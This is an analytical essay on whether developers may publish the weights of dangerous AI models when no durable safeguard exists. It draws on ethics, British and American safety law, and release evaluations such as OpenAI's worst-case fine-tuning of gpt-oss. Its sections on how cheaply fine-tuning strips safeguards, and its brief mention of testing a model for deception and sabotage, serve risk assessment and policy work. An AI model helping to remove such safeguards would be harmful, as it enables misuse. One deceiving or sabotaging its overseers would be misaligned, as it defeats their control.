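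So far the safeguard has been impossible, but developers may also say "we can't" when they mean they won't. In a second version of the invented case, a $10,000 safeguard exists but takes four months of engineering. In January, the developer must decide whether to sign a contract that commits it to publishing the weights in June. If it signs, it will have time to build the safeguard. Should it sign if everyone who knows the company expects it to move its engineers to the next model and publish in June without the safeguard?

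Philosophers discuss this problem through the story of Professor Procrastinate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and comments on it, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, the student finds a less helpful reader and gets a second-rate job. If she agrees but never reads the paper, the student gets no job. She is able to agree and read it, but if she agrees, she will not read it.

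Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she could take. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing. Possibilists would therefore tell the developer to sign the contract, build the safeguard and publish, while actualists would tell it not to sign.

Jackson and Pargetter (1986) gave the best-known defence of actualism in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. They accept the awkward consequence, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that Procrastinate ought to say no and also ought to say yes and then write. He cannot do both, but they answer that he can still do everything he ought. His duty to say no depends on the fact that he would not write, so if he said yes and wrote, he would no longer have that duty. This matters to them because they insist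 that no ethical theory should make it impossible for people to do all that they ought. Likewise, a developer that signed the contract and then built the safeguard would have broken no duty.

Each view faces a difficult case. According to possibilists, Procrastinate ought to agree even if the student will be ruined when she fails to deliver, and the developer ought to sign even if the June release would help someone start an epidemic. Possibilists can reply that the unconditional duty is to do the best thing, and that someone who is not going to do it has a further, conditional duty to do the next best. Actualists seem to excuse people too easily, since a company with a bad enough record of finishing its safety work no longer has to promise any. On Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism, the company would still have a duty to sign, build the safeguard and publish, so its record does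 not excuse it completely.

For open weights, the disagreement matters less than it first appears, because neither side recommends publishing without the safeguard, which is what the developer would do. One side recommends publishing with the safeguard, and the other recommends not committing to publish.

Possibilists and their critics can also agree about what a regulator should do. Critics point out that a friend who knows Procrastinate's habits ought to advise her to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts this because he thinks the friend should give whatever advice will work out best. He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what adults say. An adult should not tell this child to turn right, even if hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right. A regulator who knows that a developer will skip the safeguard is in the friend's position, and has good reason to refuse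 permission whichever theory is correct.

When a durable safeguard is truly impossible, possibilism and actualism also agree about what the developer should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines both so that people have a duty to do only what they can do. The two theories disagreed only about releasing the model with a durable safeguard, which is now ruled out. The developer can either withhold the weights or publish them unprotected. If withholding them is better, it is both the best available course and the one with the better actual result. Jackson and Pargetter have to reject the principle that a duty to do two things together implies a duty to do each, but the derivation of O(¬R) does not use that principle.

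As *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) describes, philosophers had concluded from Chisholm that what people ought to do depends on the best world they can reach from where they are, not on what happens in a perfect one. So even if, in an ideal world, the developer would publish the model with a durable safeguard and everyone would benefit, that is no reason to publish it in this one.

### Two rules with this structure

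American air-pollution law contains an example. The 1970 amendments to the Clean Air Act required states to draw up plans for meeting national air-quality standards, and required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to approve or reject them. Missouri's plan limited sulphur dioxide emissions from Union Electric's coal-fired power stations around St Louis. The company objected that it could not comply, for economic and technological reasons. In *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (1976), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the agency had no power to reject a state's plan on such grounds. Justice Thurgood Marshall explained that Congress had set requirements that might look infeasible, in order to force companies to develop better controls. He cited a Senate report stating that existing plants would have to meet the standard or close.

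In the notation above, a power station had to be clean or shut. If it could not be clean, it had to shut, and infeasibility was no defence. But the ruling was narrower than that suggests, because a company could still plead infeasibility when the state wrote its plan, or ask the state for a variance (an individual exemption), and the EPA could consider infeasibility when it drew up a compliance order. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but doubted that Congress, had it considered the matter, would have wanted to shut down a large city's electric utility. In 1977 Congress postponed the deadlines for meeting the national standards. The Supreme Court nevertheless relied on the case in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), when it held that the EPA may not consider cost in setting those standards.

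The case shows that a legislature can knowingly impose the conditional duty and that courts will apply it, but not that such a law is wise. Powell's worry applies to any model that many people would come to depend on. A power station that breaks the limit can stop polluting by shutting down, but a developer that breaks the conditional duty cannot return to compliance for that model, so a regulator has to act before the release to enforce the duty.

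The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in final form in July 2025, is a closer parallel. It sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, including open-weight ones. Developers who sign that chapter commit to putting a model on the market only if they have determined that its systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, they must take measures that may include restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it. They also commit to using safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. The robustness required depends partly on how the developer plans to distribute the model.

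Together, these commitments come close to the no-release view. A developer that cannot make an open-weight model robust enough to bring its risks down to an acceptable level may not publish it, even if the developer has tried its best. But the Code sets no numerical threshold for "robust", and signatories largely define for themselves which risks are acceptable. The developer in the invented case could sign the Code, decide that a $200 safeguard left an acceptable risk, and publish, although it would have to justify that decision to the EU's AI Office. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release and instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

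The Code is voluntary. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models, had committed to it, while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, and must find another way to show that it has done so. The Act's fines for these developers apply from August 2026.

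### What the argument needs

The derivation of O(¬R) is valid, but it would be equally valid with an unreasonable first premise. For example, if a rule allowed companies to sell only motors that cannot do harm, which Ng said nobody knows how to build, it would follow by the same four steps that nobody may sell motors. If the conditional duty applied to every model, it would prohibit releasing even an open-weight model that is good at translation and has no dangerous skills, because that model also lacks a durable safeguard.

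The no-release view therefore depends on the particular model being dangerous enough to need a durable safeguard. This is true by stipulation in the invented case, but with a real model, somebody has to establish how dangerous it is once its safeguards are removed, and people will disagree about who has to prove it.

The premise can also fail for a dangerous model. Perhaps a safeguard that costs $200 to remove would stop nearly everyone who would misuse the model, in which case the $10,000 standard was too high. Or an equally capable model may already be available for download, so withholding this one would protect few people. In either case, the lack of a durable safeguard would not be enough reason to withhold the model.

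The derivation also doesn't show how weighty the duty is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes duties that hold all things considered from duties that other duties can override, as when someone misses a lunch appointment to rush a choking child to hospital. If the conditional duty can be overridden, so can the duty not to release. A developer whose model was urgently needed to fight an epidemic might have a stronger duty to publish it, despite what an attacker could do with it. To treat O(¬R) as final, a defender of the view has to count what people lose when the model stays private before asserting the first line of the derivation.

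## The case for doing the best that is possible

Someone who owes $100 and has only $60 ought to pay the $60. Similarly, the best-effort view holds that the developer in the invented case, which cannot meet the $10,000 standard, ought to add the $200 safeguard and may then publish the weights.

Requiring developers to do the best that is possible gives them a substitute duty, which the excuse view does not, and keeps the benefits of open weights, which the no-release view gives up. However, while every dollar of a partial repayment is worth something to the lender, it is less clear that a fiftieth of a safeguard is worth anything to the public.

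### "Reasonably practicable"

British safety law has long used a standard of this kind. In the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a stretch of underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed and killed a man named Edwards. His widow sued the Board, which replied that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not "reasonably practicable" (CASCAIDr 2017).

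In 1949 Lord Justice Asquith held in the Court of Appeal that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". A mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses this test to decide whether companies have reduced a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* puts it as a ratio. A company may omit a precaution only if

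cost / benefit > D

where D, the disproportion factor, is greater than 1 and rises with the size of the possible harm. Suppose that filtering a training set costs $500,000 and prevents expected harm worth $200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the filter. The ratio is 2.5, however, so if D is 3 the developer must pay for it. HSE has no formula for D, and HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross.

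Several of HSE's rules would make best effort more demanding than the phrase suggests. A company cannot skip a precaution because it is unable to afford it. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. And a practice that everyone in the industry follows may still not be good enough, because new technology can make a higher standard practicable. For example, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training text. This suppressed medical knowledge as effectively as removing whole documents, with less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. A developer that filtered whole documents in 2025 might therefore need a finer filter for its next model.

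HSE also accepts that a precaution may be practicable in a new plant but not in an old one, where fitting it costs more. A finished model trained on unfiltered data is like the old plant, so its developer might have an excuse for not filtering that model's data, but would have little excuse for not filtering the data for the next model.

### What a developer would have to do

Data filtering comes first. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. It is hard to see how that could be grossly disproportionate for a dangerous model.

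The next option is staged access, in which the developer lets a small group use the model on its own servers, widens access while watching for misuse, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. The developer can withdraw the model at any point before publishing the weights. It can also let outsiders fine-tune the model on its servers, and Casper and colleagues point out that it would then want few limits on their data, so that it sees realistic misuse. In a variant called split deployment, users run most of the model themselves while the developer keeps some of its layers. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Staged access works best for catching problems the developer did not expect. A patient attacker has good reason to behave well during the trial and wait for the weights, so a trial that reveals no misuse is only weak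 evidence that a release is safe.

The developer should also attack its own safeguard before release, because otherwise it doesn't know how hard the safeguard is to remove and can't apply the test of disproportion. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how the company delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety testing and fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks.

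Few developers report doing this much. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten leading families of open-weight models from 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only gpt-oss reported tests under tampering, and none mentioned staged access or tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have taken these steps without documenting them. Even so, a standard that compares each developer with its peers, as a court could have done under SB 1047, would currently require very little. That is a good reason to adopt HSE's rule that common practice is no defence.

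Finally, the developer owes research towards better safeguards. This duty is consistent with "ought implies can", because a developer that cannot build a durable safeguard can still pay people to look for one. It also fixes a problem with the excuse view, which would let a company say "nobody knows how" every year while doing nothing to find out. Companies will probably do too little research on their own. Casper and colleagues describe their incentives as limited, and any developer can benefit from a method that another one paid for and published. Özcan and colleagues argue that companies serious about openness must show equal commitment to making their models safe. It is hard to say how much research the duty requires, because nobody can put the benefit of an undiscovered method into a cost-benefit ratio. A regulator would probably have to set a figure, such as a fixed share of the training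 budget.

### How fast the removal cost falls

If the removal cost falls by a factor of g each year, a safeguard that must stay above a budget B for t years has to start at

C ≥ B × gᵗ

In the invented case, B is $10,000 and t is 3. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, and that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. The combined rate is 1.4 × 3 = 4.2.

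| Yearly fall in cost | Removal cost needed today | Shortfall of a $200 safeguard | What the $200 becomes in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | about $27,000 | about 140-fold | about $73 |
| 4.2 times | about $740,000 | about 3,700-fold | about $2.70 |

The slower rate ignores improvements in method, so it probably makes the safeguard look stronger than it is. The faster rate may make it look weaker than it is, because the threefold figure describes training a new model, and someone attacking an old file, whose design is fixed, can use only some of the same improvements. Both rates assume steady progress and leave out the attacker's labour, which AI agents are also making cheaper. The $200 figure is uncertain as well. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the resistance of these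 filtered models depended partly on how the test was set up, so the true figure may be lower.

The cost of training an equivalent model also caps the cost of removing a safeguard. Because that training cost falls over time, a safeguard on open weights can only give temporary protection. If a model costs $10 million to train today, even a perfect safeguard would offer less than $10,000 of protection in just under five years at the faster rate, which applies here because the attacker is training from scratch.

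The largest unknown is model size, since the $200 refers to a model of about 7 billion parameters. A simple way to express the effect of size is

C = $200 × (N / 7 billion)ᵏ

where N is the number of parameters. If attackers need the same amount of text whatever the size of the model, k is about 1, because each word costs proportionally more to process. A model with 700 billion parameters would then cost $20,000 to attack, not far below the $27,000 needed at the slower rate. To reach $740,000, k would have to be about 1.8.

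Later measurements answer this only in part. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and counted the tokens of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. With filtering alone, the number fell slightly as models grew, from 130,000 to 100,000, so k is about 0.9. Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training. But when Glarou and Jaggi also trained the models against medical text at regular intervals, the number rose from 390,000 to 2.09 million, so k is nearly 1.8.

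The result does not show that large models can already meet the standard. The $200 figure is for a different method, and a model with 700 billion parameters is almost 700 times the size of the largest one Glarou and Jaggi tested. They warn that the trend may not hold for larger models or for hazardous knowledge. Removal also took very little compute in absolute terms. Processing 2.09 million tokens with their largest model takes roughly 10¹⁶ operations, or about a minute on one modern AI chip. Still, the result gives the research duty a definite target, which is a safeguard whose removal takes compute that grows faster than the model does.

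### The nearest option may not be the next best

The main objection to the best-effort view comes from economics. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition of an ideal arrangement cannot be met, meeting the remaining ones may make things worse. For example, an ideal market would have competition and no pollution. If a monopoly pollutes and nobody can stop the pollution, breaking up the monopoly brings the market closer to the ideal in one respect, but the competing firms will produce more and so pollute more. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "fallacy of approximation" for the general mistake of inferring that, because a complete package is valuable, most of it is better than none.

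The ideal for open weights is a published model with a durable safeguard. A published model with a weak safeguard looks closer to this than an unpublished one does, because it is at least published and has some protection. With illustrative figures for benefit and expected harm, the order can come out quite differently:

| Option | Benefit | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish with a durable safeguard | 10 | 2 | 8 |
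| Keep the weights private | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish with the $200 safeguard | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| Publish with no safeguard | 10 | 50 | −40 |

Here the $200 safeguard does some good, but publishing with it is still much worse than not publishing. A weak safeguard may also do harm if it persuades a developer to release a model it would otherwise have withheld, or leads health agencies to relax. Casper and colleagues worry that without shared tests of resistance to tampering, developers have an incentive to pass evaluations with superficial safeguards.

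*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theory applies to the choice of principles as well as to markets and institutions. If so, a defender of the best-effort view cannot reply that the theory leaves moral principles alone, because "get as close to the standard as you can" is one of the principles it covers. *Assessing ideal theories* concludes that the theory does not defeat the general practice of aiming at an ideal, but does oblige people who aim at one to compare the actual effects of their options. If the expected harm in the third row were 6 instead of 40, for example, publishing with the $200 safeguard would be the second-best option. The best-effort view can therefore be right about a particular model, but only a comparison of the options can show that it is.

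### Buying time

A better reply from defenders of best effort is that even a short delay can prevent harm if people use it to build defences. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs more than a model, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests. *thoughts on governing catastrophic ai misuse risk* points out that controls on DNA synthesis, specialised equipment and materials depend much less on whether models are open or closed. Closed models already give some warning of what open models will be able to do, though Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, says open models are only "a few months behind". If screening companies need ten months to prepare and open models are four months behind, a safeguard that lasts another six would be well worth having.

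The earlier formula, turned round, gives the length of the delay:

t = ln(C / B) / ln g

If a safeguard costs $200 to remove, it holds off an attacker with $100 for about two years at the slower rate and six months at the faster one. An attacker with $1,000 can afford to remove it on the first day. Anyone who can pay for a laboratory to work with pathogens can also pay $200, so any real delay there would have to come from the skill and data needed to remove the safeguard. That delay ends for everyone once one capable person posts an altered copy of the model.

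Delay also helps only if someone uses the time. If no company improves its screening during a six-month delay, the harm just happens later. Keeping the weights private also delays harm, usually for longer. The reply is therefore a strong argument for publishing with a weak safeguard rather than none, but it favours publishing over withholding only where withholding would add little further delay, for instance because another developer is about to release something similar.

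### Where the view turns into its rivals

If "best" means the best that anyone currently does, and no level of remaining risk is too high, the best-effort view permits every release. It then differs from the excuse view only in requiring the developer to do the paperwork and pay for the filter. The developer in the invented case would have done its duty if it paid for the filter and then published a model that an attacker can unlock for $200, however dangerous that model was.

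British law avoids this result by setting an upper limit. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (HSE, 2001) divides risks into broadly acceptable, tolerable and unacceptable. Companies may run a tolerable risk if they have reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. If a risk is unacceptable and they cannot reduce it, they must stop the activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. For a major industrial site, HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidance but does not intend to change these principles.

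HSE devised that figure for industrial sites and warns against applying it directly to very different risks. But a regulator that did borrow it would forbid any release that raised the yearly chance of an attack on that scale by more than 0.02 percentage points, even if the developer had done its best. For such a model, the best-effort view would have the same result as the no-release view. But nobody can currently estimate the probability of a pathogen attack to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, so the regulator would have to draw the line by judgement.

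Even without a fixed limit, the view can also become the no-release view if keeping the weights private counts as one of the precautions. The developer would then have to withhold them unless the loss from doing so was grossly disproportionate to the harm avoided. Under HSE's guidance, inspectors could not reject a design if the "very essence or ethos of the business" depended on it, and a company founded to publish open models might claim this exception. But HSE expects such cases to be rare, because a business can usually achieve its purpose in several ways. A company that wants hospitals to use its model could often serve them from its own computers. One that wants researchers to study the model's internals has fewer alternatives and a stronger claim to publish.

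## The case for judging the model as if it had no safeguards

On the remaining-risk view, a developer should assume that someone will remove any safeguard it adds, measure what the model can do without the safeguard, and release the weights only if the remaining danger is tolerable. Similarly, a parent who knows that a child can open the safety cap on a bottle of bleach stores the bottle where they would if it had no safety cap.

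Write r(M, B) for the risk that model M poses once an attacker with budget B has altered it, and τ for the highest tolerable risk. The rule is then

release M only if r(M, B) ≤ τ

A safeguard makes a difference here only if it costs more than B to remove. In the invented case, removal costs $200, so the safeguarded model is as dangerous as an unsafeguarded one in the hands of anyone who can spend more than that.

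Whether durable safeguards are possible therefore matters only for models that are above τ without them. A model that translates well and has no dangerous skills is below τ without safeguards, so its developer may publish it even if nobody ever builds a durable one. A model that would materially help someone make a pathogen is above τ, and only a durable safeguard could bring it below. Since nobody can build one, the developer has to keep the weights private. The no-release view lacked a way to tell which models are dangerous enough to need a durable safeguard, and this rule supplies one. It also requires nothing impossible, because a developer can test a model and decline to publish it.

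Data filtering is an awkward case because there is nothing for an attacker to switch off. The fair test is to let a simulated attacker try to teach the model the missing material, and to count whatever the model learns within the attacker's budget as part of its capabilities.

### Marginal risk in 2024

"Tolerable" can refer to the total danger or only to the marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made marginal risk central to the debate about open weights. It criticized researchers for showing that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens without asking whether the same information was on the internet.

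Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of what open models add to that risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged six incomplete. They found those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, but did not call them wrong.

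Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. They rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers and defenders already had tools for this and there was no known case of attackers successfully using open models instead. They rated the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made such pictures much easier for non-experts to produce and people were already being harmed by them. So the method doesn't automatically favour release. They also warned that it could not settle a release decision alone, because it leaves out the benefits of publishing and the downsides of not publishing.

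The US government took up the same concept in a study of open weights, which President Biden ordered in October 2023 and the Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compared restricting weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring, and advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time" but to be ready to act. It admitted that evidence for restrictions might arrive only after someone had released a model with the dangerous capability. Restrictions would then come too late for that model, because its weights would already be public.

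Both documents describe the models of early 2024, and their cybersecurity findings are now dated. The low rating for flaw-finding rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access so that they could prepare their defences. The assumption about defenders held only because Anthropic had kept the weights private, since publishing them would have given attackers the same tool at the same time.

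### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Developers have also begun to run the kind of test that the remaining-risk view needs. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Makers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates measure the released version, which is not the one a determined attacker would use.

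OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They kept the altered versions private and described the training only in outline, to avoid showing attackers how to repeat it. A release decision doesn't require those details, because it depends on the outcomes.

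The researchers used four of their own biology tests, covering practical laboratory knowledge, mistakes in experimental procedures and written questions about making biological threats. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more. For cybersecurity, they used puzzles from hacking competitions and five simulated computer networks. They mainly compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

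| Altered gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (closed) | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on three; similar on SecureBio's | Worse on the puzzles; neither solved any network without hints |
| DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 (open-weight) | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on written questions about threats, worse at finding mistakes in procedures | No human scores |

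The results on the written questions show why it matters which version a developer tests. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered model refused almost nothing and scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%. Altering gpt-oss did little to improve its cybersecurity results, since it had never refused those tasks and mostly failed them because of general weaknesses such as poor time management.

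Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make them. That error would make gpt-oss seem to add more risk than it did, which is safer than making it seem to add less.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the tests were meant to answer two questions. The first, about total danger, was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that attackers could not. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most tests some existing open model already came close. OpenAI wanted a satisfactory answer to each question, and both answers contributed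 to its decision to publish the model.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a confidentiality agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. One urgent request was for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance but did not disclose them. This omission is serious because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, so the judgment depended largely on the fourth, which tested finding mistakes in procedures. Outsiders can see that the altered gpt-oss was roughly as capable as o3 in biology, but they have to trust OpenAI that this level is tolerable.

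Other AI developers share this problem with OpenAI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that established industries usually set their limits using explicit methods for deciding how much risk is tolerable, whereas AI developers mostly use capability levels. A capability level describes what a model can do, but somebody still has to decide how many attacks, or how great a chance of one, would be acceptable in return for publishing it.

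### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released Inkling in July 2026. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the model's size as 975 billion parameters, about eight times that of gpt-oss-120b. The company ran its own evaluations of Inkling and a smaller version, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as hacking. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI on weapons and hacking and Apollo Research on deception and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to find the worst that an attacker could get from them, and its tests included versions with their refusals suppressed.

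In the company's own evaluations, both models performed in line with other open-weight models, and it concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already pose. The general test scores make this believable. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, Inkling solved 54.3% and GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, solved 62.1%. But general ability is only a rough guide to dangerous ability, and the model card gives no scores for the weapons and hacking tests, so outsiders have less to check than they had with gpt-oss.

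Thinking Machines Lab says it is "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance the frontier of danger. A model no more capable than its rivals can still make harm easier, for instance if it is simpler to adapt or understands images and sound. The company considered these features too. Inkling's size somewhat hinders casual misuse, since even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. But other companies offer the model over the internet, and anyone with enough money can rent the chips.

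Unlike OpenAI, the company mainly considered what the Inkling models would add to existing open-weight models, because neither Inkling model was at the frontier. Inkling could therefore have passed even if the existing models had already been intolerably dangerous by July 2026.

### Many small steps

Suppose a regulator permits any release that raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by no more than 0.02 percentage points, the figure borrowed earlier from HSE's limit for industrial sites. The regulator measures each increase from whatever is already available. Each new open model is slightly more dangerous than the last, adding 0.015 points.

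| Release | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.015 points | 0.015 points |
| 2nd | 0.015 points | 0.03 points |
| 10th | 0.015 points | 0.15 points |
| 40th | 0.015 points | 0.60 points |

Every release passes, but the regulator would have stopped the second if it had measured the added chance of an attack against the level before the first release. By the fortieth release, that added chance is thirty times the limit. If it stays there for ten years, the chance of at least one attack is about 6%. Ten organisations that each publish two models a year would reach forty releases in two years.

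Real increases would be less regular and far harder to measure, which makes the problem worse. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error several percentage points wide on some tests, so a developer could dismiss a real improvement of two or three points as noise, and the next developer could do the same. They warn that a series of open releases could reach a high level of danger without any clear jump in risk, and recommend considering total risk as well as marginal risk.

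The obvious remedy is to measure risk from a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers did not consistently specify which they used. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep", but worries that a fixed one could put careful developers at a disadvantage while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

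A better argument for the moving baseline than competition is that withholding a model may prevent very little if an equally dangerous one is already available to download. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety policies of six large AI companies and found that the companies reason in roughly this way about their safeguards. But they point out that a second dangerous model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the first, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They think switching is probably easy in most cases, but they doubt that attackers would know about the first model and think it unlikely that they would gain nothing from using both.

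European transport regulators use a principle that sounds similar, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. However, a new signalling system usually replaces the old one, so the dangers don't accumulate, whereas people can go on using earlier open-weight models after a new one is released.

The moving baseline also gives the least careful developer the most influence. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. Those models then became part of the baseline for everyone else. Including models that rivals have not yet released in the baseline would be worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

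Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully say that the worker would have developed cancer anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five owners liable.

A regulator could avoid both extremes by keeping a running total of the risk that releases add and setting a limit on it, much as fisheries regulators limit the whole catch and not just each boat's. A release that added no risk would use none of the allowance, but small increases would eventually exhaust it. The total could also fall. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which also calls for a stable limit before anyone relies on marginal risk, says that better defences could keep the added risk low even as models improve. For example, if DNA companies screened their orders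 more thoroughly, the same models would be less dangerous, which would leave room for more releases. As with HSE's limit, though, nobody can yet estimate the total very precisely.

### What tests can miss

The rule also depends on measuring r(M, B) correctly, and a developer can easily underestimate it. Wallace and colleagues had fairly small training datasets and gave the model only basic tools. They did not put back the documents OpenAI had filtered out, although they say doing so might have made the model more capable. METR mentions another route outside the review's scope. A biology start-up could extensively retrain the model for legitimate purposes and publish the retrained model for anyone to use.

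The uncertainty also grows over time, because a test shows only what a skilled team could get from a model at the time, and tools and training methods keep improving.

Testing with a generous budget gives some protection against attacks becoming cheaper. Using the earlier estimate that costs fall 4.2-fold each year, an attack that costs $1 million today would cost $10,000 in a little over three years. At the slower rate of 1.4-fold a year, the same drop would take almost fourteen years. A developer that finds a model tolerable after a million-dollar attack has therefore learned something about what poorer attackers could do with it later, but much less about techniques that nobody has invented yet. It should set τ lower to leave a margin for those techniques.

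A defender of the view might add that an attacker in 2029 will have no use for a model from 2025, which is probably true if developers keep publishing much better open models. But if governments or developers stopped new releases because the models had become too dangerous, attackers would go back to the best of the old files and apply the newest tools to them. Any mistake in the original tests would then matter a good deal.

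### Above the threshold

For models below τ, the remaining-risk view gives a clear answer and avoids the dispute about impossible duties. Many models were below τ when OpenAI published gpt-oss, but the most capable ones may be starting to exceed it. OpenAI had already begun treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology in July 2025, and open models tend to follow closed ones in capability. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach that level if progress continues at a similar pace.

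A strict defender of the view would say that the developer must then withhold the weights. This is the no-release view, except that a model that passes the test may be released. The developer in the invented case would have to withhold its model, unless so many equally dangerous models were already available that releasing it added almost no danger. Thinking Machines Lab proposes staged access as a more gradual alternative, but admits that it has not worked out what evidence should justify each step or what should halt the process.

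The assumption that every safeguard will fail is also too pessimistic in some cases, and it could discourage useful work. Suppose a developer raises the cost of removing a model's safeguards from $200 to $20,000. If a regulator ignores all safeguards, the developer gains nothing and has little reason to fund the research. Wallace and colleagues themselves say that continued safe releases will probably require methods for preventing harmful fine-tuning, among other things.

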